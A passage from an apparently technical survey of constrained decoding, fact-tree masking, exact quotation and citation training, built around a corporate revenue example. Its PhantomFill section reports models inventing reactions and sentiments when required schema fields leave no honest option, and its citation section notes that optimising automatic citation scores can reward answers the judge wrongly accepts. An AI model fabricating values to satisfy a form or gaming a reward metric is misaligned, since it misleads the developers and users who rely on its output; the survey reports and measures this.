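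The experiments cover eleven models that anyone can download, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. One task is to join the last letters of four names. In the table's "JSON throughout" column, the model writes its reasoning as a field inside the record. In the other columns, it reasons freely and then writes a short record with the answer.

| Model | JSON throughout, format and length enforced | Free reasoning, no mask | Free reasoning, format enforced | Free reasoning, format and length enforced |
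|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 2.0% | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.8% | 54.2% | 55.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.6% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.3% | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

In the first row, Llama3-8B's score rose by 17.4 percentage points, the largest gain from a rule about the answer. The whole improvement came from requiring the answer to have exactly four letters, and enforcing the format added nothing. In one case a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", which the length rule changed to "oyaa". In another it wrote the right letters with spaces between them, which the scoring marked wrong. Such a rule helps when the developer knows something about the answer that excludes the model's likely mistakes.

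In all the matched comparisons that Nguyen and colleagues report for this task and for school mathematics, adding the full constraint left average accuracy the same or higher. However, strict scoring weakens this evidence. Without constrained decoding, some models reasoned freely and put the requested record at the end, or wrapped a valid record in formatting marks, and both counted as failures. On a longer version of the letter task, none of Llama3-8B's unconstrained JSON outputs passed the parser, so its measured accuracy was zero whatever its answers were. Comparing that score with the constrained one cannot show whether forcing the reasoning into JSON made the answers worse.

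Blocking the model's preferred wording lowered accuracy in a side experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, as it did with the reduced TOML grammar. They told models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" but masked both words and allowed only substitutes such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points in the four models tested. This is consistent with the theory, because the expected answer was no longer valid.

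Despite their papers' titles, the two sides agree that small models can do far worse when they have to reason inside a record, whatever the cause, and that the safest arrangement is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the answer. Anthropic's service works this way, since its grammar does not apply to the model's thinking. The order of fields also matters, because an explanation can influence a figure only if the model writes the explanation first. The service writes required fields before optional ones, so an optional "explanation" field comes after a required figure even if the schema lists the explanation first.

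### Valid records with wrong values

Extracting values from a document resembles the revenue example more than joining letters does. The benchmark by Singh and colleagues tests it on 5,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, 209 about scanned documents and 115 about recorded meetings. All the models received the scans and recordings as text, so the results don't reflect differences in their ability to process images or audio.

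| Source | Best model | Values exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | GLM-4.7 | 83.0% |
| Scanned documents | Gemma-4-31B | 67.2% |
| Meeting transcripts | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 23.7% |

On the Wikipedia passages, the median model matched the schema 97.5% of the time. Compliance varied more on the meeting transcripts, and high compliance did not mean the values were correct. Qwen3-30B produced valid records for 99.1% of the meetings but got only 19.7% of the values right. The low scores for meetings are partly due to strict marking, which requires lists in the right order and counts every value in an invalid record as wrong. With credit for overlapping words, Gemini-2.5-Flash scores 46.4%.

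Most of these results come from models that had the schema only in the prompt. Singh and colleagues also ran a small test of enforcement on the 115 meetings, passing the schema to the provider for three models.

| Model | Valid records, before → after | Values exactly right, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% |
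| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% |

Since an invalid record scores zero, a model can gain accuracy by producing more valid records. Dividing the second column by the first gives a rough accuracy for valid records alone. With enforcement, this rises from 27.6% to 28.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and changes by less than one point for the other two models. Enforcement thus seems to have made some otherwise invalid records valid without making their values more accurate, though 115 records are too few to rule out a small effect. Oddly, enforcement didn't bring validity to 100%, and GPT-5.4 got worse. One reason could be that some outputs reached the test's 2,048-token limit.

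Singh and colleagues work for JigsawStack, whose model Interfaze-Beta ranked sixth of 21 overall. That is a reason for more caution about the ranking than about the gap between validity and accuracy, which appears in every model.

### Required fields and invented values

In those tests, the source contains the answer. In *PhantomFill* (2026), Rana Muhammad Usman, an independent researcher, studied what happens when it doesn't. Usman gave 13 models social media posts with counts of likes and replies but without the text of any reply, and asked how people were reacting. Any specific description of the reaction had to be invented.

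Usman asked for the answer in three forms: a few sentences of prose; a JSON record in which every field had an escape value ("insufficient evidence" or null); and a record with required fields and no escape value. The required fields included the general sentiment, chosen from a fixed list, and a minimum number of themes. For all three, the schema was only in the prompt, with no mask to enforce it. The table shows the share of answers with invented content, based on 40 trials per cell (53 for Opus in the two record columns).

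| Model | Prose | Record with escape values | Record with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect most clearly. In 39 of 40 prose trials, it stated that there was no information about the replies. When it had to fill in required fields, it reported a sentiment such as "mixed" every time and listed themes from replies it had never received. Haiku and Opus have low figures in the last column because they broke the format. Haiku answered in prose in all 40 trials, explaining why it could not fill in the fields honestly, and Opus refused the schema in 39 of 53. A program that expects JSON would treat those honest answers as errors.

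According to the paper's title, language models invent an answer when the form requires one. This describes GPT-5.5 better than most of the other models. Sonnet and seven of the nine open models already invented a reaction in more than 85% of their prose answers, so the form could not raise the rate much. Model size did not predict the behaviour within the Claude family either.

A second set of trials used 20 customer support tickets with no transcript of the customer's call. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing in prose or with escape values, but gave invented content in every record with required fields. The kind of field made a large difference:

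- In the field for the customer's sentiment, a fixed list, it invented a value in all 20 trials.
- In the list of complaints, it did so in 3.
- In the field for a quotation, which accepts any text, it never did, and wrote "no quote available" instead.

The three Claude models invented nothing in any form. Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose, while Opus returned a valid JSON record of its own design that gave the status as insufficient data. When the tickets did include a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the Claude models did not refuse because they generally avoid using the form.

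Telling a model not to guess only sometimes prevents invention. In an earlier version of the task, telling models not to infer sentiment reduced invention in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the instruction made no difference to four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5, although it reduced the rate of invention from 100% to 0% for the open model phi-4. This part of the study had only ten trials per model.

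#### Results with an enforced schema

The tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude did not use constrained decoding. The models could have ignored the schema, as Haiku did, so the inventions reflect a trained tendency to comply with the requested format. Usman tested enforcement separately, on five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. These models invented content in 98% to 100% of trials without an escape value, and in 100% of trials with an escape value that the mask allowed.

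The models produced the escape value 12 times, always for the level of controversy and never for the sentiment, the themes or the sample reaction. Those records also contained invented answers in other fields. (The paper's text counts 203 of these trials, while its table shows five models with 40 each.) Usman interprets this as the models refusing to use the option where it would have meant giving no answer. The counts don't establish a reason, but they show that a permitted token can go unused, since a mask only makes "insufficient evidence" possible and the model's probabilities determine whether it appears.

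All five models invented a reaction in at least 82% of their prose answers, so the test does not show how a model that usually admits ignorance would use an escape value when the format is enforced. If a field has a fixed list with no escape value, the result is predictable without an experiment, because every finished record must contain one of the listed sentiments, just as every finished form in the first example must contain a year.

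### Leaving room for a missing value

A larger benchmark suggests that stronger models do abstain when the output format lets them. For *EviBench*, Shan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,182 questions about products in Chinese shopping livestreams, then removed some of the evidence or edited it to make sources contradict each other. The requested JSON record has fields for the chosen answer, the sources, the state of the evidence and whether the model abstains.

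Of the 668 questions that called for abstention, GPT-5.5 abstained on 97.0%. Five of the six commercial models abstained on over 90%, while the four open models ranged from 16% to 56%. Given the option to abstain, GPT-5.5 also did so on 16.2% of the questions it could have answered, and the other commercial models on about 20%.

GPT-5.5 chose the right option in 86.8% of cases, the best result, but described the state of the evidence correctly in only 38.5%. The second figure may understate how well it judges evidence, because the benchmark distinguishes complete evidence from evidence that is incomplete but sufficient, and a model that labels the latter "supported" is marked wrong. More than half the questions have evidence of this kind. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also generated the questions and reference answers, which people then checked, so those two models may have had an advantage.

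For the revenue record, the choice of field determines what can happen when a filing contains no revenue figure.

| Revenue field | Possible contents when the filing gives no figure |
|---|---|
| Required number | an invented number |
| Number or null | null, or an invented number |
| Optional number | no field, or an invented number |
| Required text | "not stated", or an invented number |

The first design forces an error in every completed record. The others permit an honest answer, and how often the model gives one depends largely on its training. Usman recommends adding an escape value to every required list of options and measuring how often a given model uses that value before relying on the value.

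Technical limits, however, push developers to make fields required. Anthropic's service accepts at most 24 optional fields in a request and 16 that combine types, such as "number or null", because each one makes the grammar larger and slower to prepare. For schemas that are too complex, the documentation advises making fields required where possible and having the model supply a default if a reasonable one exists, but no default is reasonable for a company's revenue. A list of options or a text field can allow "unknown" without counting toward either limit, though a text field doesn't guarantee that the value is a number.

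An escape value such as "not stated" would not have prevented the error in the running example, because the stored filing does state a revenue of $41.2 million. If the store also held the correction, a field for conflicting sources, like the one in *EviBench*, would let the model report both figures.

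## Restricting output to stored facts, exact quotations and real sources

The mask for the revenue record accepts any number, true or false. A developer can also use masking to control content, by restricting the output to a list of acceptable strings, such as every fact in a database or every passage in a filing. The accuracy of the output then depends on what the list contains and which entry the model picks.

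### A prefix tree of permitted strings

A list of permitted strings can have millions of entries. The software stores them in a *prefix tree*, where strings that begin with the same tokens share a path from the root and branch off where they differ. After the text w, the mask allows the tokens

A(w) = {t : some string on the list begins with wt}

*Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao, Izacard and colleagues, 2020) uses such a tree to link names in a text to Wikipedia articles. Given the sentence "In 1503, Leonardo began painting the Mona Lisa", its system, GENRE, has to link "Leonardo" to the article "Leonardo da Vinci". GENRE writes the title token by token, and the mask allows only the titles of real articles. The tree for all six million titles takes about 600 megabytes. A developer can cover a new article by adding its title to the tree, without further training.

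De Cao and colleagues measured the tree's effect on six test sets using F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of the system's links that are correct with the share of all correct links that it finds. GENRE averaged 79.6 with no constraint, 85.1 with a tree of all titles, and 88.8 with a tree of only the short list of candidates supplied with each name. With either tree, the remaining wrong links all lead to real articles.

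GENRE also largely avoids the distortion that gave New York a probability of 0.60 in the head-office example. It uses beam search, which develops the most probable partial texts side by side, and it blocks forbidden tokens without rescaling the probabilities of the others. If it kept two partial texts at each step, it would first keep "Boston" at 0.40 and "New" at 0.60. At the next step, "New York" would have the model's own probability of 0.05, so the program would choose "Boston". De Cao and colleagues tested the method with and without rescaling and found that it worked better without.

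### 800 million facts from Wikidata

A tree can also store whole statements. In *ReFactX*, Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues (2025) built a tree of more than 800 million facts from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit. Each fact has a subject, a relation and a value, as in `<Danny Boyle> <date of birth> <1956-10-20>`.

The constraint applies only while the model is writing a stored fact. If a user asks when the director of *Slumdog Millionaire* was born, the model first writes a plan in ordinary text. It then writes the command "Fact:", and the program switches the mask on. The model writes a stored fact that names Danny Boyle as the director, and the program switches the mask off. The model then repeats the command, writes the fact with Boyle's date of birth, and answers in ordinary text.

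In the second fact of Pozzi and colleagues' example, the model's most probable token after `<Danny Boyle> <` is `born`, but no stored fact continues that way. Their simplified tree allows only `date` and `given`, and the model picks `date`. After the relation "date of birth", the tree contains a single value, so the mask forces 1956-10-20 whatever date the model would otherwise have produced. Unlike any format constraint, the mask therefore prevents a wrong value if the stored value is right and the model has chosen the right subject and relation.

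Other relations allow several answers. In another of their examples, `<Euro> <country> <` can be followed by any of 26 countries. The models tended to repeat facts, so the program removes each fact once the model has written it. After the facts for Slovakia and Slovenia, 24 countries remain. Every stored fact has a fixed length, so a constrained passage cannot continue forever, as a number with no length limit can.

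The tree takes up 95 gigabytes in a database on disk, and it slowed generation by 1.3% in a test of 4,000 tokens. Models that divide text into tokens differently need separate trees.

The mask guarantees that each fact the model writes is in this collection, which comes from a copy of Wikidata dated 11 December 2024. If an office changed hands in 2025, the tree contains only earlier holders, and the model cannot name the current one inside a fact. The copy also leaves out Wikidata's qualifiers, which record details such as the period a statement applies to. Any errors the volunteers had made by that date are in the tree too.

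### How often the answers were right

Pozzi and colleagues tested four models with the tree and then, using the same prompts, without the mask, so that the models wrote their "facts" from memory. They used 200 questions from each of three public collections and 278 questions about company ownership and control from a central bank's private data. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B, calculated from the published accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly) and precision (the share of given answers that were correct).

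| Questions | No mask: right / wrong / no answer | Fact tree: right / wrong / no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mintaka (general knowledge) | 82% / 16% / 2% | 56% / 5% / 39% |
| WebQSP (general knowledge) | 80.5% / 17.5% / 2% | 63.5% / 11% / 25.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (combining or comparing facts) | 56.5% / 35.5% / 8% | 81% / 5.5% / 13.5% |
| Central bank data | 18% / 61% / 21% | 43% / 43% / 14% |

On the first two collections, the tree reduced wrong answers but reduced right ones even more. The model could answer most of these questions from memory, but the prompt required it to answer "I don't know" if it had found no supporting fact. With the tree, it often found none or reached the token limit first. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the model answered poorly from memory, the tree increased right answers and greatly reduced wrong ones. Qwen2.5-72B improved even more there, from 45% right to 92.5%.

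Llama-3.3-70B also graded the answers, including its own, against the reference answers. Strict string comparison gives lower scores but the same pattern, with the model's accuracy rising from 43% to 64% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and falling from 59.5% to 40.5% on Mintaka.

The researchers built the central bank's questions from the same collection of about 10,000 facts that they put in the tree, so the stored facts agreed with the reference answers. Even with the mask, half of the answers that Llama gave were wrong. Both of the largest models answered fewer than 10% of the counting questions correctly. To count a company's subsidiaries, a model has to retrieve every one, recognise that the list is complete and add them up, and the mask doesn't help with any of these steps. Llama answered 71% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and Qwen2.5-72B answered 79%.

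The order of words in a fact also matters. The model has to begin with the subject, so a fact that begins with a parent company is hard to find when the model has only the subsidiary's name. Pozzi and colleagues added a reversed copy of each fact in the bank's data.

A language model can also get stored facts into an answer by querying a database, without a mask. Pozzi and colleagues cite an earlier system in which GPT-4 searches Wikipedia and queries Wikidata. It correctly answered 95.9% of a sample of Mintaka questions. The comparison with masking is loose, because the models differ and people graded the earlier system's answers. But unlike a prefix tree, a query engine can count and sort.

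### Real paths and right answers

*Graph-constrained reasoning* applies the mask to chains of facts from a knowledge graph, a network in which relations such as "director" connect people, places and works. As Pozzi and colleagues describe the method, a program identifies the entities named in the question, collects every path of up to two steps from them, and puts these paths in a small prefix tree. A model fine-tuned for the task writes several paths under the mask and proposes an answer for each. A more powerful model, such as GPT-4o-mini, then uses these paths and proposals to write the final answer.

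The mask applies to the paths but not to the proposed answers or the final one, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, a survey of such methods. They also describe a test on ComplexWebQuestions, a collection of questions that each take several facts to answer. Without the mask, the share of correct answers hardly changed, but far fewer of them came with a path that conformed to the graph.

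So the system often reached the right answer without a valid path. The models may have learned the answer in training, or the path may have been sound but worded differently from the graph. The mask made little difference to accuracy on this test, but it makes a great difference to someone who wants to check the reasoning, because every path it allows is in the graph.

The test measured paths only for correct answers, so it does not show how often a real path accompanied a wrong answer. This can easily happen if, for example, the question is where the director of *Slumdog Millionaire* was born. A path from the film to its producer to the producer's birthplace may be just as real as the path through the director. The mask checks that each link exists, but the model chooses between the two paths.

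### Quoting word for word

The permitted strings can also come from a document supplied with the question. A fixed grammar can't require the output to repeat a text given at run time, so the program tracks its position in the source instead.

*Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (Štulc and Drchal, 2026) has the model copy out the whole text and put tags around the passages it selects. At each step, the mask allows only tokens that continue the text exactly or form a valid tag. A cursor tracks the current position in the source, so the program can record where each passage begins and ends. If a filing mentions "$41.2 million" on three pages, the recorded position shows which one the model tagged.

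They ran the method on six datasets with six open models. Of 255,312 outputs, 56 (0.022%) failed to reproduce the source, and none of these contained a copying error. In 28, the model reached the token limit partway through the copy. In the other 28, it never finished its reasoning, which the mask does not constrain, so it gave no answer. Like the guarantee for schemas, this one therefore holds only if the output finishes. Without the mask, the same prompts produced an altered text in 34.6% of cases. When the researchers instead asked for a list of passages with a few words of context, 8.5% of the passages could not be found in the source (22.4% for legal texts).

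A passage copied exactly can still be the wrong one. On a set of questions about legal texts, the passages models tagged under the mask averaged 138 characters, compared with 63 in the reference answers. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 55.5 out of 100 for overlap with the reference passages with the mask and 56.0 without it. Štulc and Drchal suggest that the model passes every candidate as it copies the whole text, and marks too many of them. On four of the six datasets, asking for a list of passages was more accurate on average, even though the program lost some of them.

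Copying a whole contract to mark one clause is also slow. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, describe CopyGen, which lets the model write freely and takes over when it starts to quote. The program works in three steps:

1. It measures how many of the latest tokens match a continuous stretch of the source. If the match is long enough, a small trained component decides whether to start copying.
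2. Another component proposes how many tokens to copy.
3. The program checks the proposed tokens in order and keeps them up to the first that fails.

The check uses the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens, from which it calculates their probabilities. If s is the next token in the source and o(v) is the score of a token v, the margin is

Δ = o(s) − max o(v), over all v other than s

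A positive margin Δ means the model would have picked the source's token anyway. The program adds a learned correction b to the margin and keeps the token if Δ + b is above zero. Most copying errors occur where the margin is close to zero, so a small correction can keep the right token or end a quotation before it runs too long.

When a proposal fails, the program goes back to generating one token at a time, and nothing then prevents a misquotation. CopyGen's training therefore makes exact copying more likely but does not guarantee it. Across three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, CopyGen raised the average share of exactly correct outputs from 51.9% to 70.3%. The share rose from 54.5% to 88.4% for random strings resembling security keys, but only from 13.7% to 23.6% for contract clauses. Fine-tuning the models for these tasks instead raised the average to 91.3%, and using both raised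 it to 95.2%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a plain mask that allowed only continuations found in the source. It failed every contract task because the clauses had to appear inside JSON strings. JSON puts a backslash before each quotation mark and writes line breaks as codes, so a clause in a JSON string often differs from the same clause in the contract. A developer who wants exact quotations in a JSON field has to build these conversions into the constraint.

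An exactly worded quotation can still mislead by stopping too early. In one example, a model had to extract a full laboratory procedure from a scientific article. It copied the first sentence but left out the next, which described how the researchers had treated the control cells. A mask that enforces exact wording would allow this omission. It would also allow a sentence from a filing to be cut off just before the words "subject to the restatement described in note 4".

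### Enforced quotation compared with later repair

In practice a model often has to answer a question, name a source for each claim and quote the passage that supports it. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, compared three ways of getting this from two open models, under the name FullCite:

- *Prompting* tells the model to follow each claim with a document's identifier and an exact quotation.
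- *Constrained decoding* enforces the format and masks every token that would depart from the document's text.
- *Later alignment* lets the model write, then replaces an inexact quotation with the most similar passage in the document that the model named.

For the last method, the program measures the similarity of two passages by dividing the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across both, and requires a score of at least 0.7.

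The table gives three scores out of 100 for each combination. The document and passage scores are F1 scores for finding the reference documents and the reference passages within them. The similarity score measures how close in meaning a claim is to the passage cited for it.

| Questions and model | Prompting: document / passage / similarity | Constrained decoding | Later alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
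| ASQA (general), Qwen3-8B | 33.9 / 12.8 / 56.6 | 74.6 / 55.1 / 51.6 | 81.0 / 61.9 / 52.2 |
| ASQA, Gemma-3-12B | 18.2 / 12.4 / 63.6 | 39.4 / 30.0 / 72.2 | 53.2 / 41.8 / 73.5 |
| BioASQ (biomedical), Qwen3-8B | 58.1 / 6.2 / 64.9 | 43.4 / 17.4 / 53.5 | 49.3 / 24.2 / 56.8 |
| BioASQ, Gemma-3-12B | 36.6 / 28.8 / 69.4 | 38.9 / 20.8 / 76.1 | 43.4 / 20.9 / 71.9 |
| ExpertQA (32 fields), Qwen3-8B | 56.4 / 5.6 / 64.6 | 65.8 / 27.2 / 53.5 | 53.9 / 28.4 / 56.8 |
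| ExpertQA, Gemma-3-12B | 42.2 / 16.0 / 69.2 | 56.1 / 27.3 / 68.0 | 44.2 / 30.1 / 69.0 |

Constrained decoding raised the passage score in five of the six rows. The exception was Gemma on biomedical questions, where the score fell from 28.8 to 20.8, and later alignment did no better. Gemma's similarity score rose, so its quotations were closer in meaning to the claims but matched fewer of the reference passages. Constrained decoding also lowered Qwen's document score on these questions, from 58.1 to 43.4. The models tended to cite the documents that came first. Each biomedical question came with five documents, and 81.8% of the citations pointed to the first two.

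Of the three collections, only BioASQ came with reference passages. For the other two, GPT-5.4-mini extracted the passages and the researchers reviewed them, so the large gains on those two partly measure agreement with another model's selection. A quotation can also support a claim even if it isn't the reference passage.

Aligning quotations after generation matched or beat constrained decoding on the passage score in every row. The repaired quotations are also exact because a program copies them from the document, so exact wording does not require constrained decoding. Constrained decoding can also fail to produce an answer. When an output broke the format, the program retried up to three times with more randomness, then returned a fixed statement that it could not answer. On ASQA, the retries failed about 40% of the time.

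Enforcing citations also lowered the scores for yes-or-no answers. On biomedical questions, prompting scored 81.8, later alignment 69.5 and constrained decoding 63.9. Yeginbergen and colleagues discount prompting's lead because many of its yes-or-no answers had no citation. This is reasonable if an unsourced answer is useless, but the lower scores matter to a reader who wants the right answer.

### Citation by pointer

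A model can also cite a passage without writing out any of it. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes a service that divides the supplied documents into sentences or uses blocks defined by the developer. As it answers, the model uses an internal format to mark the location of the text it is citing. The service turns these marks into pointers and copies the text at each location into the response. A pointer gives a range of characters in a plain text, pages in a PDF, or the developer's blocks.

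An earlier version of Anthropic's page states that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". This makes the citations traceable by construction, since the cited document was part of the request, the location exists in it, and the quoted text appears there. The guarantee doesn't mean that the passage supports the claim, that every claim has a citation, or that the document is genuine and up to date. The same version says that in evaluations the feature was significantly more likely than prompting to cite the most relevant passages, but it gives no figures, and the documentation guarantees no minimum.

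Pointers work only for text, so the service cannot cite an image or a scanned PDF with no extractable text.

A request cannot combine citations with enforced JSON, because a strict schema leaves no place for them. Anthropic suggests that developers who want a source for each value ask for plain lines such as "revenue: 41.2", each with a citation, and turn the lines into a record afterwards. It advises against prompts that ask for only JSON, because the response might contain few or no citations.

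The developer's program must then check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the service guarantees neither. It must also check the format of each value, since the schema is no longer enforced and the model could write "about 41 million" where the database expects a number. Any citation that does appear is a valid pointer.

Another design keeps both by having a program number the passages and list their labels as the only permitted values of a "source" field in the schema. The mask then prevents the model from citing a passage that does not exist, and the program can look up the text afterwards. Anthropic warns of a delay the first time a request uses a new schema, which could happen with every question if the passages change. The label, like a pointer, may still lead to a passage unrelated to the value beside it.

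### The revenue figure under each restriction

Suppose a developer turns the store of filings into a tree of facts, with the year as part of the relation, as in `<the company> <revenue in 2025> <$41.2 million>`. (A tree without qualifiers, like the one built from Wikidata, might give a revenue with no year.) The table shows which figures the model could then write for the company's 2025 revenue. The third, $14.2 million, is a misreading of the filing.

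| Constraint | $41.2 million (filing) | $38.7 million (correction) | $14.2 million (misreading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | possible | possible | possible |
| Fact tree from the filing | possible | impossible | impossible |
| Fact tree from the filing and the correction | possible | possible | impossible |
| Fact tree from the correction | impossible | possible | impossible |

A tree built from the filing alone prevents the model from misreading the figure, but also from giving the true one. Even if the model had learned the corrected figure from news reports in its training data, the mask would still force $41.2 million. The schema that accepted any number at least allowed the true figure. If the tree holds both figures, the model's probabilities determine which one it outputs. The mask guarantees the true figure only if someone has replaced the old one and the model selects the right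 company, year and measure, since the tree also stores facts such as the revenue for 2024 and the profit for 2025.

These limits apply only while the model is writing the fact. In a system like ReFactX, the model writes its final answer without a mask, so it could produce the fact correctly and still report $14.2 million. A program can prevent this error by copying the value directly from the fact into the record.

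Exact quotation and pointers ensure that the quoted words match the source, but they do not control the claim those words accompany. The figure on page 12 is $41.2 million, so a quotation of that line is exact and a pointer to it is valid, whatever figure the answer gives. A developer who learns of the correction could mention it in the "context" field that Anthropic's service accepts with each document, which the model receives but cannot cite. The request has to include the published correction as a document for the model to cite a source for $38.7 million.

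## Fine-tuning models to cite correctly

A valid pointer to page 12 guarantees that page 12 exists, but the model still chooses which page to cite. Fine-tuning can make it more likely to choose a page that supports the claim, but this training needs a way to score citations.

### Citation recall and precision

Most of this research uses two measures from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. *Citation recall* is the share of statements in an answer that the cited passages fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that help provide that support.

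Write φ(P, s) for a judge that returns 1 if the text P implies the statement s, and 0 if it does not. Let C be the passages cited for s. The statement has a recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(C, s) = 1, with the passages in C joined into one text. A citation c is irrelevant if it does not support the statement alone and the other citations support it without c:

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

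A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant.

Suppose the revenue assistant answers in three sentences. Passage 1 gives revenue of $41.2 million for 2025, passage 2 gives $40.0 million for 2024, and passage 3 lists the company's offices.

| Sentence | Passages cited | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 was $41.2 million. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
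| This was 3% more than in 2024. | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Most of the growth came from exports. | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The second sentence needs passages 1 and 2 together, so both citations count. Passage 3 adds nothing. No passage mentions exports. Two of the three sentences have support, so recall is 67%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%. Researchers usually combine the two in a single score, citation F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 63% here.

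The corrected figure of $38.7 million means that revenue fell by about 3% instead of rising by 3%. The first two sentences are therefore false, but they still get full recall scores because the passages support them.

The precision rule can also penalise reasonable citations. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a sentence with two citations, where the first supports the whole sentence and the second supports only half of it. The second citation counts as irrelevant, although a reader might well want it.

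### From a human standard to an automatic judge

The test behind φ is the "According to P, s" test from Rashkin and colleagues, which was originally meant for human raters. They call their standard "attributable to identified sources". Raters first decide whether they can understand the statement, and only then whether the sources support it. Some judgments require arithmetic or background knowledge. For example, a passage that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes supports "The full run-time of 'The Lord of the Rings' trilogy is 558 minutes" only for someone who knows that these films make up the trilogy.

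People are too slow and expensive to score every answer in a large training run, so Gao and colleagues use an *entailment model*, which estimates whether one text implies another. Their model, TRUE, has 11 billion parameters and was trained on pairs of texts labelled by whether the first implies the second. Given the cited passages and a statement, it returns 1 if the passages imply the statement and 0 if they don't. It matched human judgements in 85.1% of cases for recall and 77.6% for precision.

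The automatic measure's errors in both directions can largely cancel out over many answers. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT's citation recall was 75.3% by the automatic measure and 74.7% by human evaluation. When Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall, the automatic score rose by 8.6 points, to 83.9%, but the human score rose by only 4.6 points, to 79.3%. On ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum that ask for explanations, the gains were closer, at 10.2 points by the automatic measure and 8.9 by human evaluation. Choosing answers by an automatic score favours those whose citations the measure wrongly accepts, and training on the score can do the same.

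An answer can also score well on citations without being useful. Gao and colleagues tried returning the first retrieved passage word for word and citing that passage as the source. These answers got almost perfect citation scores and did badly only on ALCE's separate fluency test.

### Imitation, preferences and rewards

In *imitation*, developers train the model on questions, passages and well-cited answers, which raises the probability of every token in those answers, including the citation numbers. Good examples are scarce, so developers often generate more by machine. For instance, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained models on 500 hand-labelled examples and 1,000 generated ones that passed a quality filter.

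*Preference training* trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, making the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a program gives each a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely.

GopherCite, a system with 280 billion parameters from the company DeepMind, was an early combination of these methods. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. It answers from Google search results and supports each answer with a quotation, which constrained decoding keeps exact. To train it, the researchers:

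1. prompted the original model to write tens of thousands of answers with quotations, and had people pick out about 5,000 good ones;
2. fine-tuned the model on the good answers;
3. had people compare pairs of answers, and trained a second model to predict which they would prefer;
4. used that prediction as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Raters found 80% of GopherCite's answers to factual questions and 67% of its explanations both plausible and supported. When the system declined to answer the one-third of questions with the lowest predicted answer quality, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

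Raters were instructed to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. Truth therefore affected the reward only as far as the raters' knowledge went, and few raters would know that a company had corrected its revenue. GopherCite also used whatever documents the search returned, even unreliable ones. Menick and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and concluded that "not all claims supported by evidence are true".

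Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, replaced the human raters with ALCE's automatic measures. Their program gives three kinds of reward:

- 0.2 for each item on a list of reference facts that the answer contains, and −0.2 for each it lacks;
- 0.2 for each sentence that its citations support, and −0.2 for each other sentence;
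- 0.2 for each useful citation, and −0.2 for each other citation.

The three-sentence answer would earn 0.2 for its sentences (two good, one bad) and 0.2 for its citations (three good, two bad). If the only reference fact is the 2025 revenue, the answer earns another 0.2 when the list gives $41.2 million and loses 0.2 when the list gives $38.7 million. The citation reward is the same either way, so this method can teach the model the true figure only if someone has corrected the list.

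In reinforcement learning, the program attaches each reward to the part of the answer it concerns, such as the end of a sentence or the closing bracket of a citation. This worked better on almost every measure than giving one total reward for the whole answer. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters started far behind ChatGPT but overtook it on average on all three sets of questions. However, the same entailment model supplied both the training rewards and the test scores. If it wrongly accepts a certain kind of sentence, a model can learn to write more of them, and its test score will rise as a result.

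### Rewarding a citation for its effect on the answer

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, compute a reward without an entailment model or human labels. If a citation is good, deleting the cited text should make the model less likely to write the statement, and keeping only the cited text should leave the statement likely. Write D for the whole document, E for the cited sentences and r for the statement. The two effects are:

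drop = log P(r | D) − log P(r | D without E)

hold = log P(r | E) − log P(r | D)

The reward is their sum, in which the term for the whole document cancels:

reward = log P(r | E) − log P(r | D without E)

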